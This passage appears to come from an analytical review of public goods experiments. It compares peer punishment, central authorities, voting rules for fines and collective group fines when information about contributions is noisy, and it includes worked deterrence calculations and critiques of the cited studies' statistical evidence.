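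Another possibility is that punishers often had less reason to doubt the record than the error rate suggests. In Ambrus and Greiner's noisy groups with regular fines, about half of the members free-rode in a typical round, and free-riders were never recorded as contributing. A record of no contribution was therefore correct 92 percent of the time. With strong fines, where four fifths of members contributed, it was correct 71 percent of the time. In a group where everyone contributes, it would always be wrong. Such a record is therefore weaker evidence of free-riding in more cooperative groups. A sensible punisher would become more lenient as cooperation improves, but if everyone does so, free-riding becomes safe again.

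### One punisher instead of many

If many people with poor information punish too much, a group might do better to let only one of them punish. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared peer punishment with punishment by one randomly chosen member. "Perverse punishment" is any punishment of a contributor, whether false or antisocial. As in Bonn, the error rate was 0, 10 or 50 percent, and when an error occurred, a random contribution was shown instead of the real one.

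Overall behaviour was about the same under peer punishment and under a single punisher, both with accurate information and with 50 percent errors. With 10 percent errors, punishment escalated among peers, which kept cooperation going for longer but badly reduced earnings. Fischer and colleagues report that peers often fined contributors and a single punisher rarely did, but cooperation was no higher under the single punisher. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, summarise the experiment as also showing no gain in efficiency from centralised punishment.

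A single punisher wrongly fines contributors less often than three peers do, but its punishment is no more accurate. If each punisher misreads a contributor 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is 27 percent with three peers and 10 percent with a single punisher. To deter a free-rider as strongly as three peers do, however, the single punisher must impose a fine three times as large, so a contributor's expected loss is the same. The advantage of a single punisher may be that nobody can strike back. Escalation among peers with 10 percent errors would fit this explanation, since a contributor who receives an undeserved fine may respond by punishing someone else.

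It is also unclear how much the mistaken fines themselves reduced cooperation. Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) report in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* that Fischer and colleagues could not confirm the earlier finding from Bonn that punishing contributors by mistake makes them contribute less. If mistaken fines do little to discourage people, removing them would probably not raise contributions much.

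### Voting for an authority

Markussen and colleagues asked whether people would choose peer punishment or a central authority. Their main experiment had 47 groups of five at a university in Hangzhou. Members contributed all or none of their 20 tokens, and each full contribution earned every member 8 tokens. Every group played four periods without sanctions, then four with peer punishment, in which each token spent on punishment took four from the target. They then played four periods under a central authority, a computer that took 16 tokens from anyone recorded as a free-rider. Each member paid 3 tokens a period to maintain it. Groups then voted four times, each time choosing one of the two systems for the next four periods.

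In some conditions, peers, the authority or both had information that was wrong 10 percent of the time. These errors could make a contributor look like a non-contributor or the reverse, so they could cause both false and missed punishment.

| Whose information contained errors | Share of votes won by the authority |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | About 50% |
| Peers' only | More than 90% |
| The authority's only | About 30% |
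| Both | About 70% |

The threat is credible because the computer imposes the fine automatically, and the fine is just large enough to deter free-riding. A free-rider saves 12 tokens but, with accurate information, is fined 16. With 10 percent errors, a free-rider expects to lose 14.4 tokens in fines and a contributor 1.6. The difference of 12.8 is still more than the 12 tokens saved, but an error rate above 12.5 percent would have made free-riding profitable.

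If everyone contributed, each member would earn 37 tokens a period under an accurate authority and 35.4 under an inaccurate one, a drop of about 4 percent. The actual drop was about 12 percent, so false fines alone cannot explain it. Some members presumably stopped contributing once they gained so little by continuing. Under peer punishment, errors reduced earnings by about 20 percent. Markussen and colleagues attribute this greater loss partly to poorly targeted fines and partly to members who were reluctant to punish at all. In Bonn, by contrast, punishment rose with the error rate.

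Groups clearly preferred the system with better information. When only peers made errors, significantly more groups chose the authority than when information was accurate in both systems. Markussen and colleagues also conclude that errors make groups less likely to choose peer punishment even when the authority makes just as many, but the evidence for this is weaker. The authority won about 70 percent of votes when both systems were inaccurate and about 50 percent when neither was, though this difference is not significant over the four votes combined (p = 0.33). It becomes weakly significant in regressions that control for what each group had earned under the two systems.

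Earnings do not seem to fully explain the votes. When only peers made errors, controlling for past earnings cut the shift towards the authority by around half, but the shift remained significant. Markussen and colleagues suggest that people dislike deciding whether to fine someone who may be innocent, and that an undeserved fine hurts more when it comes from another member than from an impersonal system. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not measure either feeling.

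A human authority can choose whom to punish, so its popularity also depends on those choices. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move individually between groups without sanctions, groups with peer punishment and groups with a central punisher, who was another participant. Whether players preferred a central punisher depended both on how poor the information was and on whether cooperative members were safe from punishment.

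## Requiring several punishers to agree

A group that distrusts its members' judgement can still let them punish each other but adopt an agreement rule, which requires several votes before a fine takes effect. This should protect contributors, since two or three people are less likely than one to make the same mistake or hold the same grudge. But it also protects free-riders, because several people have to notice them and be willing to act.

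### Agreement when everyone sees the contributions

Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, tested such a rule with accurate information. In Siena, 240 students played in groups of five that the computer re-formed every period. The endowment and the return from the pool were the same as in Zurich. The students played ten periods without punishment and then ten with it. In some sessions, any member could fine any other. In others, a fine took effect only if at least two of the four other members requested it, and a request that nobody else joined cost the requester nothing.

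Contributions averaged 8.5 tokens under the two-vote rule and 4.5 under peer punishment. The two-vote rule blocked 73 percent of the punishment points aimed at members who had contributed more than 15 tokens, but less than 6 percent of those aimed at complete free-riders. Across all the sessions, 70 percent of the attacks on a group's highest contributor came from one person acting alone, compared with 12 percent of those on the lowest contributor, so requiring a second vote removed most of the antisocial punishment and left most punishment of free-riders in place. In the last period, members earned 13 percent more under the two-vote rule than without punishment, and 20 percent less under peer punishment than without it.

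The four sessions with the two-vote rule differed widely. Two averaged 14.1 and 11.3 tokens, while the other two averaged 5.9 and 2.6, well within the range of the sessions with peer punishment. Participants met many others from their own session, so each condition provides only about four independent observations.

Requiring agreement worked less well in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues, 2014), an experiment with 184 students in Utrecht. Information was again accurate and groups changed every round, but each group had only four members. Contributions were highest under peer punishment, lower when two of the three other members had to agree, and lowest when all three had to. When whole sessions are compared, only the difference between peer punishment and unanimity is statistically significant.

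Voting blocked more than 90 percent of the fines proposed against people who had contributed at least as much as the others' average. It also blocked many fines that free-riders deserved. Under the majority rule, 58 percent of proposed fines had only one member's vote. Under unanimity, 81 percent of the people targeted escaped a fine because too few members voted for it. When information is accurate, whether requiring agreement helps seems to depend on how much antisocial punishment there is to block.

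### Three punishers who misread one contribution in five

In 2017, van Miltenburg and colleagues tested agreement rules for punishment under noisy monitoring. The 252 participants in Utrecht played in groups of six that changed at random after every round. Each member contributed either 20 points or nothing, and each contribution returned 8 points to every member, so a free-rider saved 12 points. A fine took 6 points from its target and cost the punisher 2.

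Members saw each other's choices correctly in half the sessions and misread them 20 percent of the time in the other half. These errors could make a contributor look like a free-rider or the reverse, and they were independent across observers. Fines took effect after one, two or three votes, depending on the rule. Each member who voted for a successful fine lost 2 points and added 6 to the target's loss. Members lost nothing for unsuccessful votes, and nobody else learned of those votes.

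Suppose that three of the five other members will vote against anyone who looks like a free-rider, and the other two never vote. Under peer punishment, a contributor escapes only if all three see the truth, so the chance of at least one fine is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

Under the two-vote rule, a wrongful punishment requires at least two punishers to make the same mistake, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Under the three-vote rule, all three must make it, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. But all three must also recognise a free-rider to punish one, which happens only 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of the time.

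| Votes needed | Chance of a fine: contributor | Chance of a fine: free-rider | Expected loss: contributor | Expected loss: free-rider | Difference (12 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.488 | 0.992 | 3.60 | 14.40 | 10.80 |
| Two | 0.104 | 0.896 | 1.30 | 13.82 | 12.53 |
| Three | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.14 | 9.22 | 9.07 |

The last column is calculated from unrounded values. In theory, only the two-vote rule deters a selfish player, because the difference exceeds 12 only under that rule. The three-vote rule almost eliminates false punishment, but it increases missed punishment so much that it deters less than peer punishment.

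With only two willing punishers, none of the rules deters, and the three-vote rule never produces a fine. With four, all of them deter. With five, the three-vote rule deters most, with a difference of about 22 points. Members would also lose by far the fewest points under this rule. In a group where everyone contributes and is ready to punish, each member would lose about 8 points a round to false punishment under peer punishment and 1.4 under the three-vote rule, including the points spent on fining others. The best threshold therefore depends on how many people will vote, which a group choosing its rules is unlikely to know.

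Both kinds of mistake become rarer as more people vote, if their errors are independent and the threshold is a majority of the willing punishers. If each voter is wrong 20 percent of the time, a decision that needs two out of three votes is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. The error rate is 5.8 percent for three out of five and 1.2 percent for six out of eleven.

### Why voting failed under noise

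Each session began with 15 rounds without punishment, followed by 15 rounds under one rule and 15 under another. Cooperation in the last 15 rounds largely carried over from the earlier rounds, so van Miltenburg and colleagues focus on the first rule used in each session. The table shows the estimated changes from the rounds without punishment.

| Votes needed | Cooperation rate, accurate information | Cooperation rate, noisy information | Earnings per round, accurate information | Earnings per round, noisy information |
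|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.42 | +0.30 | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| Two | +0.71 | −0.03 | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| Three | +0.77 | +0.04 | +16.9 | −1.3 |

With accurate information, cooperation and earnings rose as the rule became stricter. With noisy information, peer punishment raised cooperation, though its effect weakened over time, and neither voting rule changed cooperation significantly. Earnings fell significantly under all three rules.

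Voting worked very well in this experiment because people became much more willing to punish. The estimated probability of punishing an apparent free-rider was 51 percentage points higher under the two-vote rule than under peer punishment, and 55 points higher under the three-vote rule. Perhaps people voted more freely because a failed vote cost nothing and a successful one guaranteed a substantial fine. Without this change, a voting requirement could only have prevented deserved fines, since information was accurate and there was hardly any antisocial punishment, so the error rates alone do not explain the results.

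With noisy information, members' probability of punishing an apparent free-rider was 74 percentage points lower than with accurate information under the two-vote rule and 69 percentage points lower under the three-vote rule. It hardly changed under peer punishment. Members with noisy information therefore voted against an apparent free-rider at most 22 percent of the time under the two-vote rule and 31 percent under the three-vote rule. If they voted independently, a real free-rider could expect to lose no more than about 3 points under the two-vote rule and 2 under the three-vote rule, far too little to offset the 12 points saved by free-riding.

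Van Miltenburg and colleagues had expected people to vote more readily under stricter rules, because other voters would correct their mistakes. It is unclear why the opposite happened. Doubt about who had contributed can't be the whole explanation, since the same doubt did not reduce peer punishment. A voting requirement may also magnify small losses of support. If one of three willing punishers gives up, a free-rider's expected fine falls by a third under peer punishment, but to zero under the three-vote rule. Contributors may then stop contributing, and if they are also the main punishers, even fewer people will vote.

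Fining contributors by mistake, which voting prevented, also seems to have done little damage to cooperation. With noisy information, contributors were no less likely to contribute after being fined, while free-riders were more likely to contribute after a fine. Peer punishment could therefore raise cooperation despite its many mistakes, although the mistakes were expensive. False punishment may do more damage in other settings. Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran in which punishing contributors undermined cooperation about as much as failing to punish free-riders, though participants disliked false punishment more.

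Each combination of rule and information had only two sessions, with 36 to 48 participants in total. The main conclusions hold when the analysis allows for similarities within sessions, but one or two sessions that started badly could still have strongly influenced the results.

### Majority voting in fixed groups

A similar experiment at the University of New South Wales led to a different conclusion. Ambrus and Greiner (2015) reported in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* that majority voting raised cooperation and earnings compared with peer punishment, whether or not the records contained errors. They later added a condition in which one member decides alone and published the full study in 2019.

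The 480 participants stayed in the same groups of five for 20 rounds and could recognise each other by number. Each member contributed all or none of 50 points, and each contribution returned 15 points to every member of the group, so a free-rider saved 35. Under peer punishment, a member could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. Under majority voting, at least three of the four other members had to vote for a fine. The target then lost 60 points and each of the other four paid 5, however they had voted. In the "dictator" condition, the computer picked one of the four at random for each target, and that member's decision had the same consequences as a majority vote. In the noisy records, as in Ambrus and Greiner's 50-round experiment, everyone saw one contribution in ten as no contribution.

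| Records | Who decides | Average contribution (of 50) | Average fines received | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Each member | 23.3 | 6.0 | 53.7 |
| Accurate | Majority | 36.8 | 2.4 | 65.2 |
| Accurate | Dictator | 27.6 | 10.6 | 49.6 |
| Noisy | Each member | 18.8 | 6.4 | 50.9 |
| Noisy | Majority | 27.6 | 4.4 | 58.0 |
| Noisy | Dictator | 21.0 | 10.9 | 45.9 |

With noisy records, voting clearly raised earnings compared with peer punishment (p = 0.003), though the evidence that it raised contributions is weaker (p = 0.055). Noise still lowered the voting groups' earnings by about 7 points a round. The experiment had no condition without punishment, so it cannot show directly that these groups did better than they would have without fines. To earn the same 58 points without punishment, members would have had to contribute about 16 of their 50 points on average, or 32 percent.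 In the 50-round experiment, groups with noisy records and no punishment contributed only 20 percent, so voting on fines was probably better than having no punishment.

Voting blocked antisocial punishment, but it did not reduce false punishment, because all the voters saw the same errors in the record. With noisy records, contributors whose record was correct lost an average of 2.1 points a round under peer punishment and 0.2 under voting. The reported averages imply that contributors whose record was wrong lost about 15 points under peer punishment and 18 under voting.

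The dictator condition supports this explanation. A dictator faces the same choice as a member with the deciding vote, whether to pay 5 points to take 60 from the target, but needs nobody's consent. Dictators did not raise contributions significantly above the level under peer punishment, and contributors lost almost twice as much to fines.

With noisy records, both contributors and free-riders were also significantly more likely to vote against an apparent free-rider than to fine one under peer punishment, the reverse of what happened in Utrecht. Contributors tended to contribute less after individual members fined them, but not after a majority voted against them.

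### Which differences could explain the conflict

Van Miltenburg and colleagues identify five differences between their experiment and Ambrus and Greiner's:

- Groups had six members and changed every round in Utrecht, whereas those in New South Wales had five and stayed together.
- The error rate was 20 percent in Utrecht and 10 percent in New South Wales.
- Errors in Utrecht could hide free-riding as well as contributions. In New South Wales they could only hide contributions.
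- Each observer in Utrecht made separate errors, while everyone in New South Wales saw the same record.
- In Utrecht, only those who voted for a successful fine paid for it. In New South Wales, all the other members did.

Changing groups and charging only the voters cannot explain the failure alone, because voting worked well in the Utrecht sessions with accurate information, which had both features. They may still matter when combined with noise. Members of a fixed group benefit if a free-rider reforms, and they can compare a suspicious record with the same person's earlier ones. A rule that charges everyone removes the temptation to let others pay for a fine.

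The effect of the other three differences can be calculated by changing one at a time in the Utrecht game, again with three willing punishers. The table shows how much more a free-rider can expect to lose than a contributor.

| Change to the noisy Utrecht game | One vote | Two votes | Three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.80 | 12.53 | 9.07 |
| Errors 10 percent of the time | 14.40 | 15.70 | 13.10 |
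| Errors affect contributors only | 14.40 | 16.70 | 17.86 |
| Everyone sees the same record | 10.80 | 10.80 | 10.80 |

Either halving the error rate or making free-riding always visible would bring all three rules above the 12 points needed for deterrence. If free-riding were always visible, the strictest rule would deter most, because a free-rider could no longer escape through a voter's mistake. With a shared record, the three punishers always agree, so the three rules are equivalent and none would deter free-riding.

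These calculations suggest that the lower error rate and the accurate detection of free-riders are the most likely explanations. However, they assume that three people are willing to vote, and in Utrecht this willingness collapsed. A shared record may help members stay willing after all, because a member who sees a free-rider knows that everyone else does too and can expect them to vote the same way.

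Participants in Utrecht also had more reason to doubt that an apparent free-rider had really failed to contribute. If 80 percent of members contribute, half of the apparent free-riders in Utrecht are really contributors, compared with 29 percent in New South Wales. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think cooperation was easier in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment because the groups were smaller and fixed, there was less noise, and free-riders were detected accurately.

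The size of the fines may also have mattered. In New South Wales, three votes were enough for the full fine of 60 points, 1.7 times what a free-rider saved. In Utrecht, two votes brought a fine of only 12 points, equal to what a free-rider saved, and each punisher who misread the record made the fine smaller. In *Endogenous Peer Punishment Institutions in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Van Miltenburg (2018) let groups of six decide whether to allow punishment and how severe it could be. Van Miltenburg reports that punishment raised cooperation and earnings even with noise, especially when fines could be severe. But participants with noisy information believed they were earning less under severe fines than under the other options. Those who saw apparent contributors punished also became less willing to allow punishment in later rounds.

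## Fining the whole group

Voters who decide on a fine still have to know who deserves it, but in many groups the combined result is much easier to see than each person's part in it. Duell and colleagues give the example of residents who can tell that someone in their building has dumped too much rubbish but don't know who did it. A charge on the whole building may then be the only feasible sanction. A group fine needs no evidence about individuals, but contributors pay it along with the free-riders.

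Duell and colleagues tested group fines in an experiment where information about individuals was very unreliable. The 316 participants played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, they either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, and each contribution earned every member 10 tokens. They also received 10 tokens a round that they could not contribute. After each round, everyone learned the group's exact total and received a signal about what each other member had done, which was correct 60 percent of the time. Errors could make a contributor look like a free-rider or the reverse, and they were independent across observers.

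### How a group fine changes the game

Under peer punishment, a member could pay 5 tokens to take 15 from another. With signals this poor, even if three peers are willing to punish, a free-rider can expect to lose only 9 tokens more in fines than a contributor, which is less than the 10 saved by free-riding.

The group fine also took 15 tokens and cost 5, but every member paid both, losing 20. The table shows what a member earns, including the 10 extra tokens, if the group has committed to imposing the fine whenever anyone fails to contribute.

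| Other members who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 50 | 40 |
| Two | 20 | 30 |
| One | 10 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

Contributing now earns a player more, but only if all three of the others contribute too. If even one of them does not, the group is fined anyway, and a player who contributes loses another 10 tokens by doing so. The committed fine therefore turns the public goods game into a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what the others choose. It has one equilibrium where everyone contributes and earns 50 tokens, and another where nobody contributes and everyone earns 10. Without the fine, a group in which nobody contributes would earn 30 each, so committing to the fine leaves such a group much worse off.

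A selfish member gains 10 tokens by contributing if all three others contribute and loses 10 otherwise, so contributing makes sense only if the chance that all three will contribute is at least one half. If the others decide independently, each must be about 79 percent likely to contribute, or 93 percent in a group of ten with the same gain and loss. A member who never contributes, or a learning program that still occasionally tries free-riding, can make the fine useless for everyone else.

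Duell and colleagues offer a reason to expect the better outcome. Someone who expected nobody to contribute would not commit the group to a fine, since it would cost 20 tokens and achieve nothing. Members who see the fine in force can therefore infer that whoever chose it expected cooperation, which may encourage them to contribute. This inference is rather weak in this experiment, however, because the computer picked one member's vote at random to decide whether to impose the fine. Members learn only what that one person expected, and the other three may have voted against the fine.

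If the group were fined only when fewer than three members contributed, one stubborn free-rider could not trigger the fine. This more forgiving rule would also let one member free-ride safely, earning 60 tokens while the other three earned 40. Every member would prefer to be the free-rider, and the group has no obvious way to decide who it will be.

### Why members must commit beforehand

If members decide on the fine only after a round is over, it costs each of them 20 tokens and cannot bring back the missing contribution. Mengel and colleagues trace the point to the economist Bengt Holmström, who argued in 1982 that a team has no incentive to destroy what it has just produced, even if it has missed its target. He concluded that group sanctions need an outsider who can withhold the team's earnings. (A mediator is another possible source of commitment.)

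Anger at free-riders could make the threat credible without commitment, but it would have to be strong. The *Online appendix for “Cooperation through collective punishment and participation”* calculates how strong. Under peer punishment, a member pays 5 tokens to take 15 from a free-rider, so a member who is sure of the target need only value each token taken at a third of a token. An uncommitted group fine costs the member who chooses it 20 tokens and takes 20 from the free-rider. That member must therefore value the free-rider's loss as much as their own money, whereas a committed group fine requires no anger.

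The appendix also considers players who mistakenly believe the game might go on indefinitely. Such players might contribute simply because they fear that one act of free-riding will end cooperation for good. With these payoffs, that fear is enough to make them contribute if they put the chance of another round at one third or more. An uncommitted group fine does not make cooperation easier for them, because the fine must be worth carrying out, which requires them to put that chance at one half or more.

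### If the total is misread

The participants always saw the correct total, but in practice totals can be wrong too. Duell and colleagues do not work out how much error a group fine can tolerate, so the calculations below extend their analysis.

Suppose that the reading of the total is wrong with probability η, so that a full total looks like a shortfall or a shortfall looks like a full total. If the other three members contribute, a fourth who contributes expects to lose 20η tokens and one who free-rides expects to lose 20(1 − η). The fine deters if the difference is at least the 10 tokens saved by free-riding:

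20(1 − 2η) ≥ 10, so η ≤ 0.25.

At an error rate of 25 percent, each member of a fully contributing group would lose 5 tokens a round to false alarms, a quarter of what cooperation is worth to them. At 10 percent, each would lose 2 tokens a round.

Three willing peers could tolerate more error than this, up to about 39 percent each. The group fine has the advantage in this experiment only because the total is exact while the individual signals are wrong 40 percent of the time. If both were wrong 30 percent of the time, only the peers could deter free-riding.

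A group fine can make up for poor information about individuals only if the group can measure its total directly, as with a bank balance or a water level. If the group instead estimates the total by adding up readings of individuals, each 60 percent accurate with independent errors, all four readings will show a contribution only 13 percent of the time when everyone has contributed. The group would then pay the fine in 87 percent of rounds when all four members contribute and in 91 percent when one does not, so free-riding would add less than one token to a member's expected fine. Each reading would have to be right about 87 percent of the time before the fine could deter free-riding, and even then a group in which everyone contributed would pay it in about two rounds out of five.

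### Results with and without commitment

Duell and colleagues compared groups that could not punish with groups that used one of four sanctions. The sanction was either peer fines or a group fine, and members decided whether to impose it either after seeing the round's results or before anyone contributed. When they decided beforehand, the computer carried out the fines, and everyone knew which commitments were in force before choosing whether to contribute. For group fines, all four members voted and the computer followed one vote chosen at random.

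The table gives averages for the last ten of the 50 rounds. Earnings are per member per round, after fines.

| Sanction | Members who contributed | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 36.8 |
| Peer fines, no commitment | 28.7% | 33.5 |
| Group fine, no commitment | 29.7% | 33.7 |
| Peer fines, committed | 49.7% | 35.1 |
| Group fine, committed | 66.3% | 41.5 |

The last row is less certain than it looks. Its figures come from a regression that compares the four sanctions. Another regression in the same paper compares the committed group fine with no punishment and ordinary peer punishment, and it implies that 62 percent contributed and that members earned 40.0 tokens. The two results should agree because they cover the same condition and rounds. The number of observations in the first regression corresponds to 49 groups, but the paper lists 71 for those four conditions. The regression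 therefore seems to omit some groups, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The committed group fine did well on either figure. Cooperation in the last ten rounds was 28 percentage points higher than without punishment, a clearly significant difference. The fine seems mostly to have prevented a decline. In the first 25 rounds, groups facing the fine contributed no more than groups without punishment. Contributions then fell in groups with no punishment or ordinary peer punishment, but stayed about level under the committed group fine.

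Without commitment, the group fine achieved nothing. The reported earnings imply that members lost about 2.3 tokens a round to it in the last ten rounds, so they must have imposed the 20-token fine about once every nine rounds. Nearly every round had at least one free-rider, and a fine imposed so rarely is far too weak to offset the 10 tokens gained by free-riding.

More surprisingly, commitment also seems to have helped peer fines, which should not deter at all when signals are this poor. The increase of 21 points is only weakly significant. Deterrence probably doesn't explain it, because members committed to few fines and each one raised the expected cost of free-riding by only 3 tokens. A group of four could commit to as many as twelve fines, with each member threatening the other three. Groups that committed to fewer than four contributed the most (61 percent over the whole experiment),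 and those that committed to seven to nine contributed the least (52 percent). Perhaps groups whose members trusted one another saw less need for threats.

Duell and colleagues argue that commitment and a group fine are effective in combination. Their evidence is suggestive but not strong. With commitment, the group fine led to more cooperation than peer fines, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.092). The interaction, which measures whether the two features together do more than the sum of their separate effects, is 15.6 points with a standard error of 14.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The interaction for earnings is not significant either. Commitment both made the fine binding and let members know about it before they contributed, and Duell and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

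The gain in earnings is weaker than the gain in cooperation. In the last ten rounds, members with the committed group fine available earned 3.2 tokens more than those who could not punish, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. They earned 4.3 tokens less in the first half of the experiment and slightly less over all 50 rounds. Whether the fine raises earnings overall therefore depends on how long the group stays together.

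The committed group fine looks better than the alternative of making peer fines harsher. In the earlier version of the study, Mengel and colleagues report on six groups whose members could take 30 tokens from one another for the same price of 5. Three such fines would widen the gap between a free-rider's and a contributor's expected losses to 18 tokens, enough to deter free-riding, but the contributor would also expect to lose 36 tokens a round to false punishment. Contributions rose, but earnings fell to roughly half those of groups without punishment. Strong fines had paid off in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, where the record was wrong far less often.

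The comparison with peer punishment also depends on the chosen error rate. Mengel and colleagues found that ordinary peer fines kept cooperation high at an error rate of 10 percent. They ran the rest of the experiment at 40 percent because they wanted to study a case where peer fines fail. They did not pre-register the experiment, so readers cannot check which comparisons they had planned. Duell and colleagues say they omit no observations, though the working paper reports leaving out some sessions because participants had received wrong information.

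### Is it the fine, or the kind of group that wants one?

In rounds where the committed group fine was in force, 81 percent of members contributed, compared with 43 percent in rounds without it. The fine may not account for all of this difference, because groups that vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with.

We can separate the two explanations because the computer picks one vote at random. If two of the four members want the fine, the computer will pick a vote in favour half of the time. Chance alone then decides which of these groups get the fine, so any difference between those that get it and those that don't should be an effect of the fine.

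| Votes for the fine | Contributed, fine in force | Contributed, no fine | Earnings, fine in force | Earnings, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | – | 36.6 |
| One | 55% | 44% | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| Two | 76% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| Three | 92% | 56% | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| Four | 98% | – | 48.1 | – |

The fine raised contributions by 33 points with two votes in favour and by 36 points with three, and both differences are significant. With one vote, the increase was 11 points and not significant (p = 0.32). Weighted by how often each case occurred, the average effect is about 26 points. The simple comparison of 81 and 43 percent gives a difference of 38 points, so roughly a third of that difference seems to reflect the kind of group that votes for a fine.

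Where only one member wanted the fine, it reduced average earnings by 4 tokens, though this difference could be due to chance. One would expect a reduction in the coordination game, because members who doubt that everyone else will contribute should keep their tokens, and the whole group is then fined.

The main text and the online appendix differ on what members voted on. In the main text, they voted for or against a fine for any shortfall. In the appendix's instructions, they made four separate decisions, one for each total below 80 tokens. The appendix may simply contain the wrong instructions, since Mengel and colleagues describe an additional condition that resembles this. The earnings in the table are also odd. If 43 percent of members contribute and nobody pays a fine, average earnings should be 30 + 20 × 0.43 = 38.6 tokens, but they were 34.6 in the rounds with two votes and no fine.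 This gap suggests that some of these groups did pay fines, which would make the comparison between groups with and without the fine less reliable.

### A group fine that did not work

Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. In the experiment, 108 Columbia University students played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each student could contribute up to 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned half a token to every member. In each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group's contributions. Under individual sanctions, anyone who had contributed fewer than 11 tokens then lost 7. Under group sanctions, all three members lost 7 if any of them had contributed fewer than 11. In half the groups, members could also punish one another after the check, spending 1 token for every 2 taken from the target.

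| Sanction imposed by the computer | Average contribution, no peer punishment | Average contribution, peer punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 8.20 | 11.35 |
| Group | 8.06 | 10.03 |

Without peer punishment, contributions were almost the same under the two sanctions and declined from about the fifth or sixth round. With peer punishment, contributions were lower under group sanctions, the opposite of what Chapkovski had expected. A group fine gives members another reason to discipline a free-rider, because they will have to pay for the next offence themselves, and supporters of group sanctions often rely on this argument.

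The 1.3-token difference is statistically significant in Chapkovski's test (p = 0.01), but the test appears to treat every contribution in every round as a separate observation. Members of a fixed group influence one another, and there were only nine groups in one condition and ten in the other. In a regression that accounts for repeated choices by the same person, the overall effect of group sanctions is −0.7 tokens with a standard error of 1.2. The safest reading is that the group fine brought no improvement, and the evidence that it was worse than an individual fine is weak.

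Chapkovski also reports a large gender difference. When peers could punish, men contributed an average of 14.7 tokens under group sanctions and women 8.1, but women contributed more than men under individual sanctions. This pattern did not appear without peer punishment. Chapkovski had not set out to study gender, and the averages imply that only about eight men were in the condition with both group sanctions and peer punishment.

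### Commitment, consent and unfairness

This fine failed because it was too small. A member who contributes 11 tokens gives up 5.5, while the expected fine for contributing too little, with checks in one round out of three, is a third of 7, or about 2.3 tokens. The fine would have had to be at least 16.5 tokens to make compliance worthwhile. Members in Duell and colleagues' experiment also lost about 2.3 tokens per round to the uncommitted group fine, and that was too little as well. Lack of commitment cannot explain the failure here, because the computer imposed the fine automatically.

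Neither of Chapkovski's fines should have influenced a selfish player, and the group fine gave such a player even less reason to comply than the individual one. Under individual sanctions, keeping the tokens adds 2.3 to the expected fine whatever the others do. Under group sanctions, it adds 2.3 only if both of the others comply, because otherwise the group already faces the fine. About half of the contributions in groups without peer punishment were below the threshold. If members had decided independently, both of the others would have complied only about a quarter of the time, and keeping the tokens would have added around 0.6 tokens to the expected fine.

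Still, 28 percent of all contributions were exactly 11 tokens, so many participants may have followed the rule even though it did not pay. However, Chapkovski points out that people often contribute about half of their endowment in such games without any rule. Whether a rule seems fair may matter a great deal for people who obey it without being forced to.

The experiments also differ in whether participants consented to group fines. Chapkovski's participants had no say, while those of Duell and colleagues voted in every round. To support consent as an explanation, Mengel and colleagues cite Nalbantian and Schotter's *Productivity under group incentives* (1997), in which the experimenters imposed a contract that paid everyone a low wage if the group missed its target. Effort was higher at first but declined, and by the end it was no higher than without the penalty.

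In the voting experiment, though, the fine was often in force against the wishes of half the group or more. Members voted for it only about 46 percent of the time, and all four wanted it in just 83 of 1,150 rounds. Even with two members in favour and two against, it raised contributions considerably. Having a vote may be enough to make people accept a fine they voted against. It is also possible that consent matters little and that the fine worked because it was large and certain. Duell and colleagues did not test this by imposing the same committed fine on groups that had not voted.

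The fairness objection to group fines is that the punisher knowingly fines people who have done nothing wrong. Contributors who are fined for somebody else's free-riding may reasonably ask why they should keep contributing. In Chapkovski's questionnaire, more than half of participants rated group sanctions as unfair, and those who thought their sanction fairer contributed more. Chapkovski regards this as a key reason for the poor results. But participants gave these ratings after playing, so some may have thought the rule unfair because their group had done badly under it.

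An experiment that Chapkovski discusses suggests that people will cooperate under a rule they consider unfair. In *Blind Justice*, Fatas, Morales and Ubeda (2010) excluded one randomly chosen member from sharing in the pool when the group's average contribution was too low. Participants found the procedure unfair, yet it raised cooperation significantly. The chance of exclusion grew with the number of offenders, which gave members a stronger financial reason to comply than Chapkovski's fine did.

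Duell and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that taking part in the decision may itself be a form of fairness, which makes people willing to accept the threat. They add that choosing a general rule may feel less personal than singling out another member. Both suggestions are plausible, but the study did not measure whether participants thought the fine was fair. At the end, participants in every condition with punishment reported being less trusting than those without it, and trust did not differ significantly between group fines and peer fines.

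The objection also has an answer that does not depend on anyone's feelings. When information about individuals is this poor, peer punishment hurts contributors too. If all members were ready to punish, each member of a fully contributing group would lose 24 tokens a round. Under a committed group fine, the same group would lose nothing, because when the total is known exactly, the fine is imposed only if somebody has actually failed to contribute.

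That answer holds only where the threat of a fine works. When all four members wanted the fine, it cost each of them about 1.5 tokens a round on average, judging by their contributions and earnings. When only two wanted it, it cost each member about 10 tokens, even though three quarters of the members were contributing. Contributors therefore lose the most when the group is divided about the fine.

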